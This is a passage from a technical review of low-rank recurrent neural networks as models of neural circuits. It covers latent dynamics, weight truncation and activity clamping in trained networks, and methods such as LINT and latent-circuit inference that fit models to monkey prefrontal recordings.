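Real wiring is unlikely to be exactly low-rank, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic included a random part. The random weights are independent of m and n and have a typical size of g/√N, where g sets their strength. The structured weights, which form the low-rank part, are of order 1/N. With 1,000 units and g = 1, a random weight is around 0.03 and a structured one around 0.001. The structured weights still control κ because their small effects add up in the same direction, while the random effects largely cancel.

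Averaged over many draws of the random weights, the current into unit i at a fixed point is still κm_i. The random part adds a Gaussian deviation to each unit's current, with a variance of g² times the mean squared rate. This lowers the average gain and so reduces κ. The eigenvalues of the full weight matrix determine when the resting state at zero becomes unstable. Almost all of them lie within a disc of radius g in the complex plane, and a single outlier lies at the overlap of m and n. The network acquires its two structured states if the outlier passes 1, and its activity becomes chaotic if the disc's radius passes 1. When the random and low-rank parts have comparable strength, both can happen together, and individual units then fluctuate chaotically around averages that still follow m.

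This is more encouraging than the error bounds based on singular values in the previous section, since random weights of this size are not a small correction to the matrix. But κ alone no longer suffices, because its fixed points also depend on the variance of the currents, and the chaotic state requires a third quantity. The argument also assumes that the random part is unrelated to the structured part, which training can violate. For example, when a learning rule trains an output that feeds back into a fixed random network, the learned rank-one term is correlated with the random weights.

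The theory predicts that if low-rank connections generate the low-dimensional activity, two neurons that both contribute strongly to its main principal components should tend to have stronger than average connections with each other. There should be no such relation if the activity merely follows low-dimensional input. Combining activity recordings with connection measurements could test this, though Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic warn that the correlation may be weak because the structured weights can be very small.

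### Why one population is not enough

A population here means a group of units whose weights come from the same distribution. It need not correspond to a cell type or a place in the brain. If the network has a single population whose weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, its possible dynamics are very limited, however many latent variables there are.

Beiran and colleagues show this using the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix. Each real eigenvalue λ above 1 creates a pair of fixed points on opposite sides of the origin, where the gain has dropped to 1/λ. Suppose the eigenvalues are 3 and 2, with perpendicular eigenvectors. At the pair for eigenvalue 2, the gain is 1/2, so a small displacement towards the other pair grows at the rate −1 + 3/2 = 1/2 (with τ = 1). At the pair for eigenvalue 3, the gain is 1/3, so a small displacement towards the other pair shrinks, because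 its rate is −1 + 2/3 = −1/3. Only the pair with the largest eigenvalue is stable and all others are saddles, so the network has at most two stable fixed points.

If a rank-two network instead has complex eigenvalues σ ± iω with σ above 1, its state oscillates, settling into a limit cycle on which the gain is 1/σ. The state rotates at ω/σ radians per time constant, so eigenvalues of 2 ± 0.8i give a period of about 16τ. If two real eigenvalues are exactly equal and above 1, the two fixed-point pairs merge into a continuous ring of fixed points. Finite networks only approximate this ring, because their randomly drawn weights never have exactly equal overlaps. In simulations with 1,000 units, the state moved quickly to the predicted ring and then drifted slowly along it, usually towards one of two stable points.

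The limitation arises because all units share one average gain. When κ₁ is large, the units saturate, which also weakens the feedback on κ₂, so one latent variable ends up suppressing the other. A two-bit flip-flop needs four stable states, so the weights of the rank-two network that Dinc and colleagues trained on that task cannot closely resemble a single Gaussian cloud centred on zero.

Splitting the units into two populations can remove the competition. If half the units have encoding and embedding weights only for κ₁, and the other half only for κ₂, each latent variable has its own gain. Each also has two stable states if the overlap within its population exceeds 2, which gives four combined states when both do. The threshold is 2 rather than 1 because each population makes up only half of the average.

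More populations also help when there is only one latent variable. Beiran and colleagues describe a rank-one network with three stable states, which has two equally large populations. The feedback on κ is now

½ [σ₁G₁(κ) + σ₂G₂(κ)]

Suppose the overlaps are σ₁ = −3 and σ₂ = 4. At the origin both gains are 1, so the total feedback is 0.5, which is too weak to overcome the leak, and the origin is stable. If the first population has much larger embedding weights, its units saturate at small values of κ and its negative contribution disappears. The feedback then rises towards 2, and κ grows until the second population saturates too. This produces a stable state on each side of the origin, with an unstable point between the origin and each stable state. Adding populations that saturate over different ranges can produce more stable states along the same line. With enough populations, a Gaussian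 mixture can approximate any distribution of weights.

The same principle may explain context-dependent choice. Suppose the motion input overlaps with n only in population A, and the colour input only in population B. A strong constant input that signals the motion context could saturate B and reduce its gain to nearly zero. The colour input would still change the currents of B's units, but it would hardly affect κ. This resembles the monkeys' prefrontal recordings, where irrelevant information was present but did not influence the choice. A network can also solve a similar task without separate populations, as Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic showed by building one from random rank-two weights.

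### Flat currents and curved rates

Dinc and colleagues also object that current-based low-rank networks force neural activity onto a flat surface with only as many dimensions as there are latent variables and inputs. But activity in large recordings has a high linear dimension. If this objection were right, it would be a strong reason to prefer the rate-based form.

The relation x = Mκ + W_in v + b describes a flat surface of input currents x. Dinc and colleagues write this current as r in the current-based equation and call it neural activity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic interpret φ(x) as the firing rate, and the rates are not confined to a flat surface. For example, if three units have embedding weights 0.5, 1 and 3, doubling κ from 1 to 2 doubles all three currents, which stay on a straight line. The rates go from about 0.46, 0.76 and 1.00 to 0.76, 0.96 and 1.00. They follow a curve because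 the units saturate at different values of κ.

A rate-based low-rank network has flat currents too. Its currents are x = Wr + W_in v + b, where v now stands for the input it receives, and since W = ME and κ = Er, this is again Mκ + W_in v + b. The equality is exact at every moment, with no remainder. We already know that the two forms match when the input is steady. For a changing input, differentiating x and using the rate equation gives

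τ dx/dt = −x + W φ(x) + W_in (v + τ dv/dt) + b

This is the current-based equation with input u = v + τ dv/dt, so v is the smoothed version of u. A rate-based network with the smoothed input v and a current-based network with the original input u therefore have identical currents and latent variables if they start from matching states. The textbook chapter *Fast Transients and Rate Models*, from Neuronal Dynamics, also treats the two forms as equivalent after a suitable adjustment of the input, even for complex networks.

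The match is imperfect in the other direction, because no set of rates in the low-rank rate-based network can reproduce a remainder x_⊥ in the current-based network. Conversely, many patterns of rates correspond to the same currents. The two forms can therefore respond differently for a short time after a perturbation. Because r lags, the two kinds of rate are equal only when the network is at rest.

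The dispute is therefore about which variable to compare with recordings. Electrodes outside a cell detect its spikes, and calcium imaging measures a signal that follows them, so the firing rate is the natural choice for both. Compared this way, the current-based network does not predict flat activity any more than the rate-based one does. The objection still holds for an analysis that fits the currents directly to recorded rates, or for any other model with a linear map from latent variables to recorded activity.

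Dinc and colleagues also object that, in the current-based model, each neuron's activity can only rise or only fall as a latent variable increases. The same is true of their own rate-based tanh network at rest, where r_i = tanh(Σ_p m_ip κ_p) without inputs or offsets. Avoiding this restriction requires a richer embedding map, such as the one in their networks with several kinds of connection between units.

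### What noise adds

So far the remainder x_⊥ has been a brief transient, but noise that affects each unit separately keeps renewing it. In a large current-based network, these independent deviations mostly average out of the sum that drives κ, though, as with random weights, they reduce the average gain and leave fluctuations of order 1/√N. A rate-based network with noise added to dr/dt is simpler, because the noise enters κ = Er only as a weighted average and the equation for κ requires no other information about the units.

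Noise also makes the activity partly reflect the encoding weights. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025) derived this in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* for a linear network with weights W_ij = k m_i n_j, where m and n have length 1. The activity is the sum of a local part, in which each unit smooths its own noise, and a recurrent part, which always points along m.

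If a single noisy signal reaches all units through an input vector w, the activity stays in the plane spanned by m and w, as in the familiar low-dimensional picture. The vector n affects only the amount of activity along m. If w is orthogonal to n, the network behaves as though it had no recurrent connections.

When every unit receives independent noise, the activity instead fills all N dimensions, with the same variance in every direction perpendicular to the plane of m and n. Within that plane, one direction has more variance than the rest and another has less. For example, when m and n are at right angles, a chance fluctuation along n drives activity along m, so activity along the two directions becomes correlated. With τ = 1, k = 2 and noise of unit strength, the variance is about 1.71 in the amplified direction, 0.29 in the suppressed direction and 0.5 in each direction perpendicular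 to the plane. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues find that for weights of rank K, the recurrent contribution spans 2K dimensions under this kind of noise, compared with K when the noise is low-dimensional.

In principle, spontaneous fluctuations contain information about both sets of weights. But in a network of 1,000 units, the amplified direction in this example accounts for only about 0.3% of the total variance. The suppressed direction is the last principal component, which a standard analysis would discard. The calculation also assumes a linear network, whose gain does not change with its state.

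*Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) avoids the remainder by letting noise reach the units of its current-based networks only through the columns of the embedding matrix. The noise moves the state within the flat surface of the currents but never off it, so the latent variables follow a noisy equation of their own. The examples include the van der Pol oscillator, with 64 units, and two chaotic systems, the Lorenz system with 512 units and the Dadras system with 1,024. Other networks move between several memories, either in response to an input or spontaneously in a fixed order.

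In this construction, the noise in the latent variables must have the same strength everywhere, because the noise in the units does not depend on their state. The unit noise must also be correlated across units in a precise way, which the paper justifies as a mathematical convenience, not as a description of measured noise. Shared input to a brain area might produce roughly this kind of correlation, but noise from each neuron's own synapses and spikes would not.

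## Testing the low-dimensional account in trained networks with known weights

Researchers know every weight in a network they have trained and can set its activity to any value, so they can test directly whether a few latent variables account for what the network does. They can simplify either the weights or the activity, then run the network on its task without retraining it.

### Truncating weights and clamping activity

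Weight truncation starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes the recurrent weights as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + … + s_N u_N v_Nᵀ

The u vectors are orthonormal, as are the v vectors, and the singular values s are ordered from largest to smallest. Each term, or weight component, turns activity along v_i into a current along u_i, so u_i acts as an embedding vector and s_i v_i as an encoding vector. Truncation keeps only the k largest components, which leaves a network of rank k.

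In activity clamping, the researcher converts the activity of all units into principal-component values at every time step, changes some of these values and converts the result back. The network's output and its next step both use the altered activity. Fixing a component at its average shows whether the network needs it. Fixing it at its usual value in a particular situation shows whether the network then behaves as if it were in that situation.

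Clamping all but the first k principal components at their averages also produces a low-rank network. If r̄ is the average activity and V is the N-by-k matrix of the axes kept, the recurrent current becomes

W r̄ + W V κ, with κ = Vᵀ(r − r̄)

The first term is a constant offset. The second contains k latent variables, with encoding matrix Vᵀ and embedding matrix WV. Both tests therefore replace the original network with one of rank k or less. They differ in how they choose the directions, since truncation uses the size of the weights and clamping uses the variance of the activity.

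### Successes with a flip-flop and a hidden Markov model

Dinc and colleagues limited the weights of their two-bit flip-flop network to rank two, so its entire latent dynamics can be plotted as a two-dimensional vector field. The plot includes the four stable states and shows that two of them disappear when an input is added.

A pair of four-unit networks, one per bit, gives an idealised version of this map. Suppose an input u_p raises the currents of units 1 and 2 in network p and lowers that of unit 3 by the same amount. Then

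dκ_p/dt = −κ_p + 1.5 tanh(2κ_p + u_p)

Without input, each variable has fixed points at −1.49, 0 and 1.49, which gives nine fixed points in the plane. Four are the memories, four are saddles between neighbouring memories, and the one in the centre is unstable in every direction. Once u₁ exceeds about 1.30, κ₁ has only a positive fixed point. Both memories with a negative first bit disappear, and the two that remain differ only in the second bit, so the input sets the first bit without changing the second.

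The trained flip-flop network is not a very demanding test of the low-dimensional account, because its rank guaranteed a closed equation in two variables and training determined only the form of that equation. Dinc and colleagues point out, however, that low-rank weights often approximate the weights of networks trained without a rank limit.

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, put no limit on the rank and trained networks to emulate hidden Markov models. These models seem badly suited to continuous latent variables because they jump at random between discrete states, each of which produces symbols with its own probabilities. In the simplest model, the chance of switching between two states was 5% per step. One state produced the first of three symbols 99% of the time, and the other produced the third.

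The networks had 50 to 200 ReLU units, which output their input current when it is positive and zero otherwise. Their only input was Gaussian noise, drawn afresh at every step. Three outputs set the probabilities of the three symbols, and a random draw picked one. Since a random process has no single correct sequence, training minimised the Sinkhorn divergence, a measure of the distance between two collections of sequences, here the network's and the Markov model's. The trained networks closely matched the Markov model in how often each symbol appeared, how often the symbol changed and which symbol followed which.

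Without noise, the network's activity always decayed to a single fixed point, although the flip-flop might lead one to expect a stable fixed point for each hidden state. With noise, the activity circulated around a loop in the plane of the first two principal components. The loop had two slow regions, one for each common symbol. Noise moved the state around within a slow region until it reached a zone at the edge, where a small push could send it off. It then travelled quickly to the other slow region, along much the same path whatever the noise did. Networks trained on more richly connected Markov models combined several of these loops. A search for fixed points in the absence of noise would have missed these dynamics.

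In the 150-unit network trained on the two-state model, six units trigger the switches, in two groups of three, one for each direction. Units within a group excite each other and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, containing about 70 units, accumulate the noise and eventually push one of the groups over its threshold. When Torre and colleagues silenced the trigger units, or removed the noise that reached the populations feeding them, the state stayed in its slow region. Doubling the activity of the trigger units made the state overshoot the opposite region. Similar changes to units outside these populations did not stop the switching.

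The two-dimensional picture showed where switches happen, but finding what starts them required looking at individual units. Torre and colleagues did not clamp the remaining principal components, so it remains open whether two variables would be enough to run the network. The networks may also imitate the Markov model imperfectly in how long each state lasts. Torre and colleagues describe the switching as almost periodic, whereas a Markov model is equally likely to leave a state at the next step whether it has been there for one step or fifty. Statistics on single symbols and successive pairs can't reveal this difference, but whole sequences from the networks were also about as close to the Markov model's sequences as the Markov model's sequences were to each other.

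### A path integrator that needs its small weights

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) applies both tests to a more demanding task, path integration, which means tracking one's location by adding up one's own movements. A simulated agent moves along a track of length 200 and earns a reward by stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go. Going moves it forward at a random speed, which it receives as an input on the next step. On half of the trials a cue also indicates when the agent is in the reward zone, and on the rest it has to work out its location from the speeds.

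Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks by reinforcement learning, using 54 designs with three random starting points each. The designs varied in the number of units (64, 256 or 512), the nonlinearity and the number of feedforward layers before and after the recurrent network. Just over half of the networks learned the task. The detailed results come from one network with 512 ReLU units, but they repeated the main clamping tests on 92 successful networks and got similar results.

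The first two principal components of the activity traced a loop, and position along the loop corresponded to location on the track. To test whether the agent uses this representation, Hawes and Nolan clamped the two components at values from different track locations. The agent stopped everywhere on the track when the values came from inside the reward zone or just before it, and nowhere when they came from far outside the zone. Clamping also affected cued trials, so the cue did not fully override the internal estimate of location. These results are strong evidence that two latent variables steer the agent's behaviour.

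With only the first four components free to vary and the rest clamped at their averages, the network could still track location but earned less reward. It needed 15 components to get more than 99% of the rewards. Hawes and Nolan then clamped components one at a time. The third, which carried information about speed, seemed to matter only when speeds differed from those in training. The sixth accounted for just 4.1% of the variance, and clamping it hardly affected how well location could be decoded, but it reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. The activity stayed on its usual loop and the units kept to their usual range of rates, so the clamp had not simply pushed the network into an abnormal state. By contrast, multiplying all recurrent weights by 1.1 drove the activity far off the loop and left only 12.8% of the reward.

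The weights also appeared low-dimensional at first. The two largest singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the others, and the directions in which these two weight components drive activity closely matched the first two principal components. A network truncated to its five largest weight components still earned over 75% of the rewards. Its first stops on uncued trials were in the right place, though it made too many further stops after the reward zone. But the network needed at least 224 components to earn more than 99% of the rewards.

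The small components mattered even more at unfamiliar speeds. When Hawes and Nolan halved the speeds, a network with 128 components earned nothing on uncued trials because it either failed to stop or tended to overshoot the zone. At double speed, truncated networks tended to stop too early, and they needed more than 128 components to match the full network's accuracy.

To find out what the small components do, Hawes and Nolan moved the agent at constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. The activity in the two largest weight components then gave the wrong location, too far ahead or too far behind depending on where the agent was. In the full network, the error disappeared on the next step. When they cut the network down to two weight components just before that step, the error remained. Keeping four components reduced it, but full correction took more than 224. When they deleted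 the connections through which the smaller components influence the two largest, uncued reward quickly fell to zero. Each of these connections is weak, so the correction comes from the combined effect of many.

Finally, to find the units with the most influence on where the agent stops, they silenced the recurrent output of one unit at a time and measured how far this moved the most likely stopping place. Changing the activity of fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by this measure, shifted the stopping place predictably. They needed larger groups to get the same effect when they chose units by their loadings on the principal components, which measure how much each unit contributes to a component. Units with similar loadings could differ greatly in their influence, so the principal components could be used to steer the agent but did not identify the most influential units.

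### Large weights are not always important weights

This one agent needed 15 principal components of activity to perform above 99%, but at least 224 weight components. Hawes and Nolan conclude that precise behaviour requires high-rank weights. That seems too strong, because the clamped network had recurrent weights of rank 15 at most and still earned almost every reward at the usual speeds. Their experiments show that deleting the smallest weight components does damage, but not that every low-rank replacement would fail.

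A small change to the four-unit example shows how the two tests can disagree. The change adds connections of weight 2.5 from unit 1 to units 3 and 4, and connections of weight −2.5 from unit 2 to the same two units. Units 1 and 2 always receive the same drive, so if they start with equal rates, the added currents cancel and the network behaves exactly as before. But the added weights form a component with a singular value of 5, while the component that stores the memory has a singular value of about 3.46. Truncating the weights to rank one would therefore keep the added component and remove the one that stores the memory.

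Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, had found the same kind of mismatch in networks of 100 tanh units. They trained the networks on context-dependent integration, an abstract form of the monkeys' motion-or-colour task, and on sine-wave generation. Fewer than ten principal components captured over 95% of the variance in activity. Yet when they truncated the weights of their example networks, they had to keep 88 components for integration and 86 for sine-wave generation, even though they accepted up to four times the original error.

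Adding components also made performance jump up and down. In one network, 60 components gave the right answers in a pair of test conditions, but adding the 61st made the network give the same answer in both. The 61st component changed the flow only in a small region, but trajectories pass through that region at the start of a trial.

Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics at states that the network visits. Removing a direction a, a vector of length 1, from the output of the recurrent weights leaves

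Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

The resulting change in the next step is proportional to |a·(Wr)|, so the most important direction at any one state is that of the recurrent current Wr. Combining many visited states gives what Krause and colleagues call operative dimensions. In this construction, they are the principal axes of the recurrent current, calculated without subtracting the mean. Across 20 networks per task, 15 operative dimensions were enough for context-dependent integration and 29 for sine waves.

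In the modified four-unit network, the large added weights would not affect this method's result because they never carry current. The same reasoning may explain the path integrator. A correction signal can occupy a few directions of activity and still pass through hundreds of weight components, because the singular value decomposition depends only on the weights, not on which activity occurs.

The weakness of operative dimensions is that they depend on which states are used to find them. Directions based on random states performed much worse than those based on visited ones. A reduction built from familiar activity may also fail under new inputs. The path integrator, for example, needed more than 35 principal components at unfamiliar speeds, compared with 15 at familiar ones. Different situations may also require different directions. In the context-dependent network, operative dimensions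 from one context worked poorly in the other, but those from trials ending in one choice worked fairly well for the other choice.

### When the output is not in the largest principal components

The variance of the activity is a better guide than the size of the weights, but it can also mislead. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose output is a weighted sum of activity, z = w·x. The size of this output is

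|z| = |ρ| |w| |x|

where ρ is the correlation between the output weights and the activity. If the output weights are ten times larger and the activity and output stay the same size, ρ must be ten times smaller. Training with small output weights therefore tends to produce "aligned" networks, whose largest principal components contain the output. With large output weights, training tends to produce "oblique" networks, whose output depends on much smaller components of the activity.

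In a task that required the output to rotate clockwise or anticlockwise, two principal components reproduced an aligned network's output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) but captured almost none of an oblique network's output (R² = 0.005). The oblique network needed eight components for a good reconstruction, although five accounted for 90% of its variance. Its two largest components rotated in the same direction on both kinds of trial, while the output rotated in opposite directions, so the usual two-dimensional plot would mislead an analyst about what the network was producing.

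The large components still sustain the dynamics, although the output comes from a small signal that accompanies them. When Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed the activity of an oblique network along the large components, the output's rhythm shifted permanently. A push of the same size along the output weights caused a much larger immediate error, but the network soon returned to its normal course. When trained with noise, oblique networks also develop negative feedback that suppresses fluctuations along the output weights, where even small fluctuations would cause large output errors.

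Oblique networks may be common in practice, because standard software starts training with large output weights. The correlation between activity and fitted output weights also varies across recordings from monkeys. It was 0.04 to 0.07 in motor cortex during a cycling task, and 0.17 to 0.23 when monkeys moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface. For these interfaces, researchers typically choose output weights that lie within the largest principal components. The differences between the recordings are much smaller than those between the simulated networks, and the datasets differ in other ways, such as whether they average over trials.

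### Which tasks favour a few variables

The flip-flop task is about the most favourable case for a low-dimensional account. Schuessler and colleagues measured how much separately trained networks differed from one another on five tasks. The gap between aligned and oblique networks on this measure was smallest for the flip-flop task and largest for the rotation task.

In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) found a similar contrast by deleting parts of the weights in 64-unit networks. Dräger used the Schur decomposition, which describes the weights as orthogonal activity patterns with one-way connections between them. In networks trained on a three-bit flip-flop, the most harmful deletion of a group of these connections raised the unexplained share of the output's variance from about 0.5% to 10%. In context-dependent integration, the share rose from 1% to about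 95%, and in sine-wave generation it rose to over 200%, which is worse than a constant output. The deletions did not remove equal amounts of weight, and there were only three networks per task, so the exact figures matter less than the ordering.

A likely reason is that the flip-flop's stable states correct errors, while integration accumulates them. If a deleted weight adds a constant error of 0.01 to the velocity of κ in the four-unit example, the memory at 1.49 shifts by about 0.01 and stays there. On a line attractor, the same error moves the stored value by 1 after 100 time constants, because nothing opposes it. Errors in the phase of a sine wave accumulate in a similar way. A rough copy of the latent dynamics can therefore be enough for tasks that end in one of a few categories, unless an error at a critical moment sends the state to the wrong category, as the 61st component did.

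The path-integrating agent fits this explanation, because its truncated versions still did well at unfamiliar speeds when a cue marked the reward zone and made exact integration less important. Hawes and Nolan saw the same difference between cued and uncued trials in a second agent, which had to find a reward in a two-dimensional maze. With 16 weight components, this agent earned as much as the full network on cued trials, but it needed 64 to do so on uncued trials. Even with 64, its routes were much less efficient than the full network's, and both its routes and its representation of location kept improving as Hawes and Nolan restored more.

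## Inferring latent dynamics from recorded activity

Truncating weights and clamping activity are only possible when every weight is known. A brain recording doesn't include the weights. It provides the activity of some neurons, usually a few hundred, along with the stimuli and the animal's choices. To infer latent dynamics, researchers choose a model with K latent variables, simulate it, compare the result with the recording and adjust the parameters until the two match. The four methods in this section all do this, but with different assumptions about how each neuron's activity depends on the latent variables.

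### Fitting a low-rank network to trajectories

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, introduced LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories). It fits a current-based network with one model unit for every recorded unit:

τ dx/dt = −x + W φ(x) + W_in u, with W_ij = (1/N) Σ_p m_i^(p) n_j^(p)

The sum runs over the K latent variables, and φ is tanh. Gradient descent adjusts the embedding weights m, the encoding weights n and the input weights to minimise

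L = Σ [φ(x_i(t)) − φ(x̂_i(t))]²

where x is the target activity, x̂ is the model's, and the sum covers all units, time steps and trial conditions. The loss does not include performance on the task.

As a check, Valente and colleagues generated activity from 512-unit networks of rank one or two, trained on four tasks, and fitted new networks of the same rank. The fitted networks reproduced 91% to 98% of the variance in activity, but their weights correlated with the originals at only 0.39 to 0.57. Much of this mismatch does not affect the activity because, as explained earlier, the only parts of n that matter in a large network with Gaussian weights are its overlaps with m and with the input weights. When they removed the rest of n from both networks, the correlations rose to between 0.93 and 0.99 for three tasks and to 0.63 for the fourth, in which the network had to compare two stimuli separated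 by a delay.

The remaining part is called the effective connectivity, and it can misrepresent a single unit. In the four-unit example, the part of n that lies along m is (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5). Replacing n with this part leaves the latent equation unchanged but gives unit 4, whose true encoding weight is zero, as much influence as the other units. LINT's predictions are therefore more trustworthy for large groups of units than for single units.

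LINT also works on networks trained without a rank limit. For context-dependent choice, a rank-one fit reproduced the activity, whereas truncating the original weights required rank four or five, and a much higher rank under some training settings. The fitted network also performed the task when connected to the original output weights. In a harder task, the network had to report the K-th last item in a sequence, and the rank LINT needed grew linearly with K.

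Each unit in a LINT model corresponds to one unit of the original network, so the model can predict the effect of silencing units. Valente and colleagues sorted the units of the rank-one model by their weights and found two populations with strong context inputs. The context cue changed their gains in opposite ways, much as in the two-population mechanism described earlier for low-rank networks. Silencing one population in the model reduced performance in only one context. Silencing the same units in the original network had the same effect, although the populations could not be identified from that network's own weights. This is strong evidence that the fit captured the mechanism as well as the trajectories.

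They then fitted networks to Mante and colleagues' prefrontal recordings of 727 neurons from one monkey and 574 from the other. They averaged the activity over trials for each of 72 combinations of motion, colour and context, kept the first 12 principal components and subtracted each neuron's average across conditions. Rank-one networks predicted held-out conditions with R² of 0.66 and 0.57 for the two monkeys, and higher ranks barely improved the predictions. The quality of the fit varied between neurons, and for 14 neurons in the first monkey, all with low firing rates, the model's squared error was more than twice the variance of the neuron's activity.

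The fitted weights were also very uneven. Silencing the model neurons with small weights (570 of 727 for the first monkey, 389 of 574 for the second) did not significantly affect performance. Valente and colleagues take this as a hint that a minority of neurons does the computation, but they could test this only in the model. They also assumed that the choice signal arises within the recorded area, so the model would explain the signal with recurrent weights even if it came from elsewhere.

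*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026), a newer method with a loss like LINT's, uses a second network to generate separate low-rank weights for every trial. In simulations, it recovered the ring of fixed points in a network that had to remember a direction. In recordings from monkey motor cortex, it found stable fixed points grouped by reach direction. But the fitted networks have no input term, so their recurrent weights can absorb the effect of inputs. In one test, the simulated data came from a network with sinusoidal input of various frequencies, and the eigenvalues of the inferred weights changed with the frequency even though the true recurrent weights stayed the same. The changes that Jamkhandi and colleagues report between preparing and making a reach could have a similar cause.

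### Latent circuits

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, wanted latent variables that would be easy to interpret. Each of theirs is a node in a small circuit:

r = Qκ

dκ/dt = −κ + [w κ + w_in u]₊

z = w_out κ

The brackets [ ]₊ stand for a ReLU. The K-by-K matrix w holds the connections between nodes, and z is the output. The N-by-K matrix Q spreads the nodes over the units. Its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so κ = Qᵀr recovers the nodes from the activity. In the terms used earlier, Q is a static linear decoder and Qᵀ a linear encoding map. The loss is

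L = Σ |r − Qκ|² + |z − w_out κ|²

summed over trials and time steps. The second term requires the circuit to perform the task as well as match the activity.

The circuit's connections can reveal something about the large network's weights, even though the fit never uses them. Suppose the large network is rate-based with ReLU units, and its activity follows Qκ exactly. Substituting r = Qκ into its equation gives

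[W Qκ + W_in u]₊ = Q [w κ + w_in u]₊

As long as every unit and every node is active, the brackets can be dropped, and multiplying by Qᵀ gives QᵀWQ = w, provided κ and u vary in enough directions. The small circuit's weight matrix is then a projection of the large one, which may have any rank. The relation is only approximate if the fit is imperfect or if units become inactive. By the same relation, changing the connection from node j to node i by δ corresponds to adding δ q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i is the i-th column of Q.

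Langdon and Engel trained a network of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units on context-dependent choice. They fitted an eight-node circuit to its activity, with two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice, and this circuit explained 96% of the variance in held-out activity. Each motion or colour node excited the node for the choice it supported. The motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes, so the network solved the task by suppressing the irrelevant stimulus, as older hand-built models do.

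QᵀWQ, computed from the large network's actual weights, had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted connections, which supports the fitted circuit. Langdon and Engel then weakened the pattern in the large network's weights that corresponds to inhibition of the colour nodes by the motion context. Colour began to influence choices on motion trials, as the circuit predicted. Weakening the pattern that links red to the choice "right" made that choice rarer on colour trials. Each intervention slightly changes weights throughout the matrix, so neither corresponds to a single unit or connection in the large network.

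The recorded activity constrains the fitted circuit, so the task term in the loss does not determine it alone. Langdon and Engel tested this by shuffling the activity between trial conditions and refitting the model. The new circuits performed the task almost as well, but their connections agreed much less with those of the best original fit. Langdon and Engel also trained 200 networks from different starting weights. The resulting circuits fell into three clusters. Two of them treated left and right evidence asymmetrically, but all three used suppression.

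### Two readings of the same prefrontal recordings

Langdon and Engel's result seems to contradict Mante and colleagues, who found that irrelevant motion and colour remained strong in prefrontal cortex. Langdon and Engel therefore fitted their model to the same recordings, using the neurons with enough correct trials (483 from one monkey and 323 from the other). The irrelevant stimulus was clearly suppressed along the latent circuit's axes in both monkeys. When they removed the connections between nodes and refitted the model, they found other axes in the same data with much less suppression, as Mante and colleagues had.

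They returned to their artificial network to find out which kind matters for behaviour. Training a linear decoder to read out motion gave an axis along which the motion signal was equally strong in both contexts. Stimulating the units along this axis had little effect on choices, while equally strong stimulation along the circuit's motion axis shifted choices. They could not do this in the monkeys, so they analysed errors instead. If suppression prevents errors, it should be weaker on error trials in which motion and colour favoured opposite choices, and this was the case in both monkeys and both contexts.

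This makes suppression a serious candidate for the monkeys' mechanism, though the evidence from error trials is only correlational. The selection vector of the 2013 study may also be compatible with suppression. Langdon and Engel found the same arrangement of vectors in their networks and regard it as a local, linearised description of the suppression.

LINT could hardly have found this kind of suppression in the recordings. Its currents are x = Mκ + W_in v, where v is a smoothed copy of the input, so each stimulus contributes the same amount along its own input axis in every context. In a rank-one model, the recurrent contribution lies only along m, so it cannot cancel the motion and colour signals separately. In the latent circuit, the stimuli enter through nodes that other nodes can inhibit. The two methods therefore allow different mechanisms, and a good fit by one doesn't rule out the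 other's mechanism.

The quality of the two fits is also hard to compare because the R² values cover different parts of the activity. Langdon and Engel report R² of 0.88 and 0.76 for the two monkeys, but only for activity within the subspace spanned by Q, which contained 11% and 7% of the total variance. The circuit's own trajectories therefore account for roughly 10% and 5% of the total variance. LINT's R² values of 0.66 and 0.57 refer to data that Valente and colleagues had already reduced to 12 principal components.

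### Stochastic networks and spikes

LINT fits averaged trajectories with a deterministic model, but real neural activity differs from one trial to the next. A deterministic model can explain such differences only by different starting states or inputs, or by chaotic dynamics that amplify tiny differences. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, instead make noise part of the latent dynamics:

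τ dκ/dt = −κ + E φ(Mκ) + Γ ξ(t)

Here ξ is white noise, and the matrix Γ sets its strength and correlations. As in the stochastic networks described earlier, the noise enters the units' currents only through the columns of M, which keeps the latent dynamics closed. For continuous signals, the model observes a weighted sum of the latent variables plus measurement noise. For spikes, the count of neuron i in each time bin follows a Poisson distribution with mean

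softplus(a_i x_i − b_i), with x = Mκ

where a_i and b_i are fitted constants and softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x) is a smooth version of ReLU.

The latent trajectory is now unknown even for given parameters, so the fit has to consider many possibilities. Pals and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates P candidate trajectories, called particles, in parallel. At each time step, the algorithm moves every particle to a compromise between the network's prediction and an estimate based on the data. It gives each particle a weight w that reflects how well the particle accounts for the new data and for the network's dynamics, with a correction for the way the algorithm chose the move. Particles with large weights are then likely to be copied and those with small weights to disappear. The weights give an estimate of the probability of the whole recording:

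p̂(y) = Π_t (1/P) Σ_k w_t^(k)

Training maximises the expected value of log p̂(y), which is a lower bound on the true log-probability.

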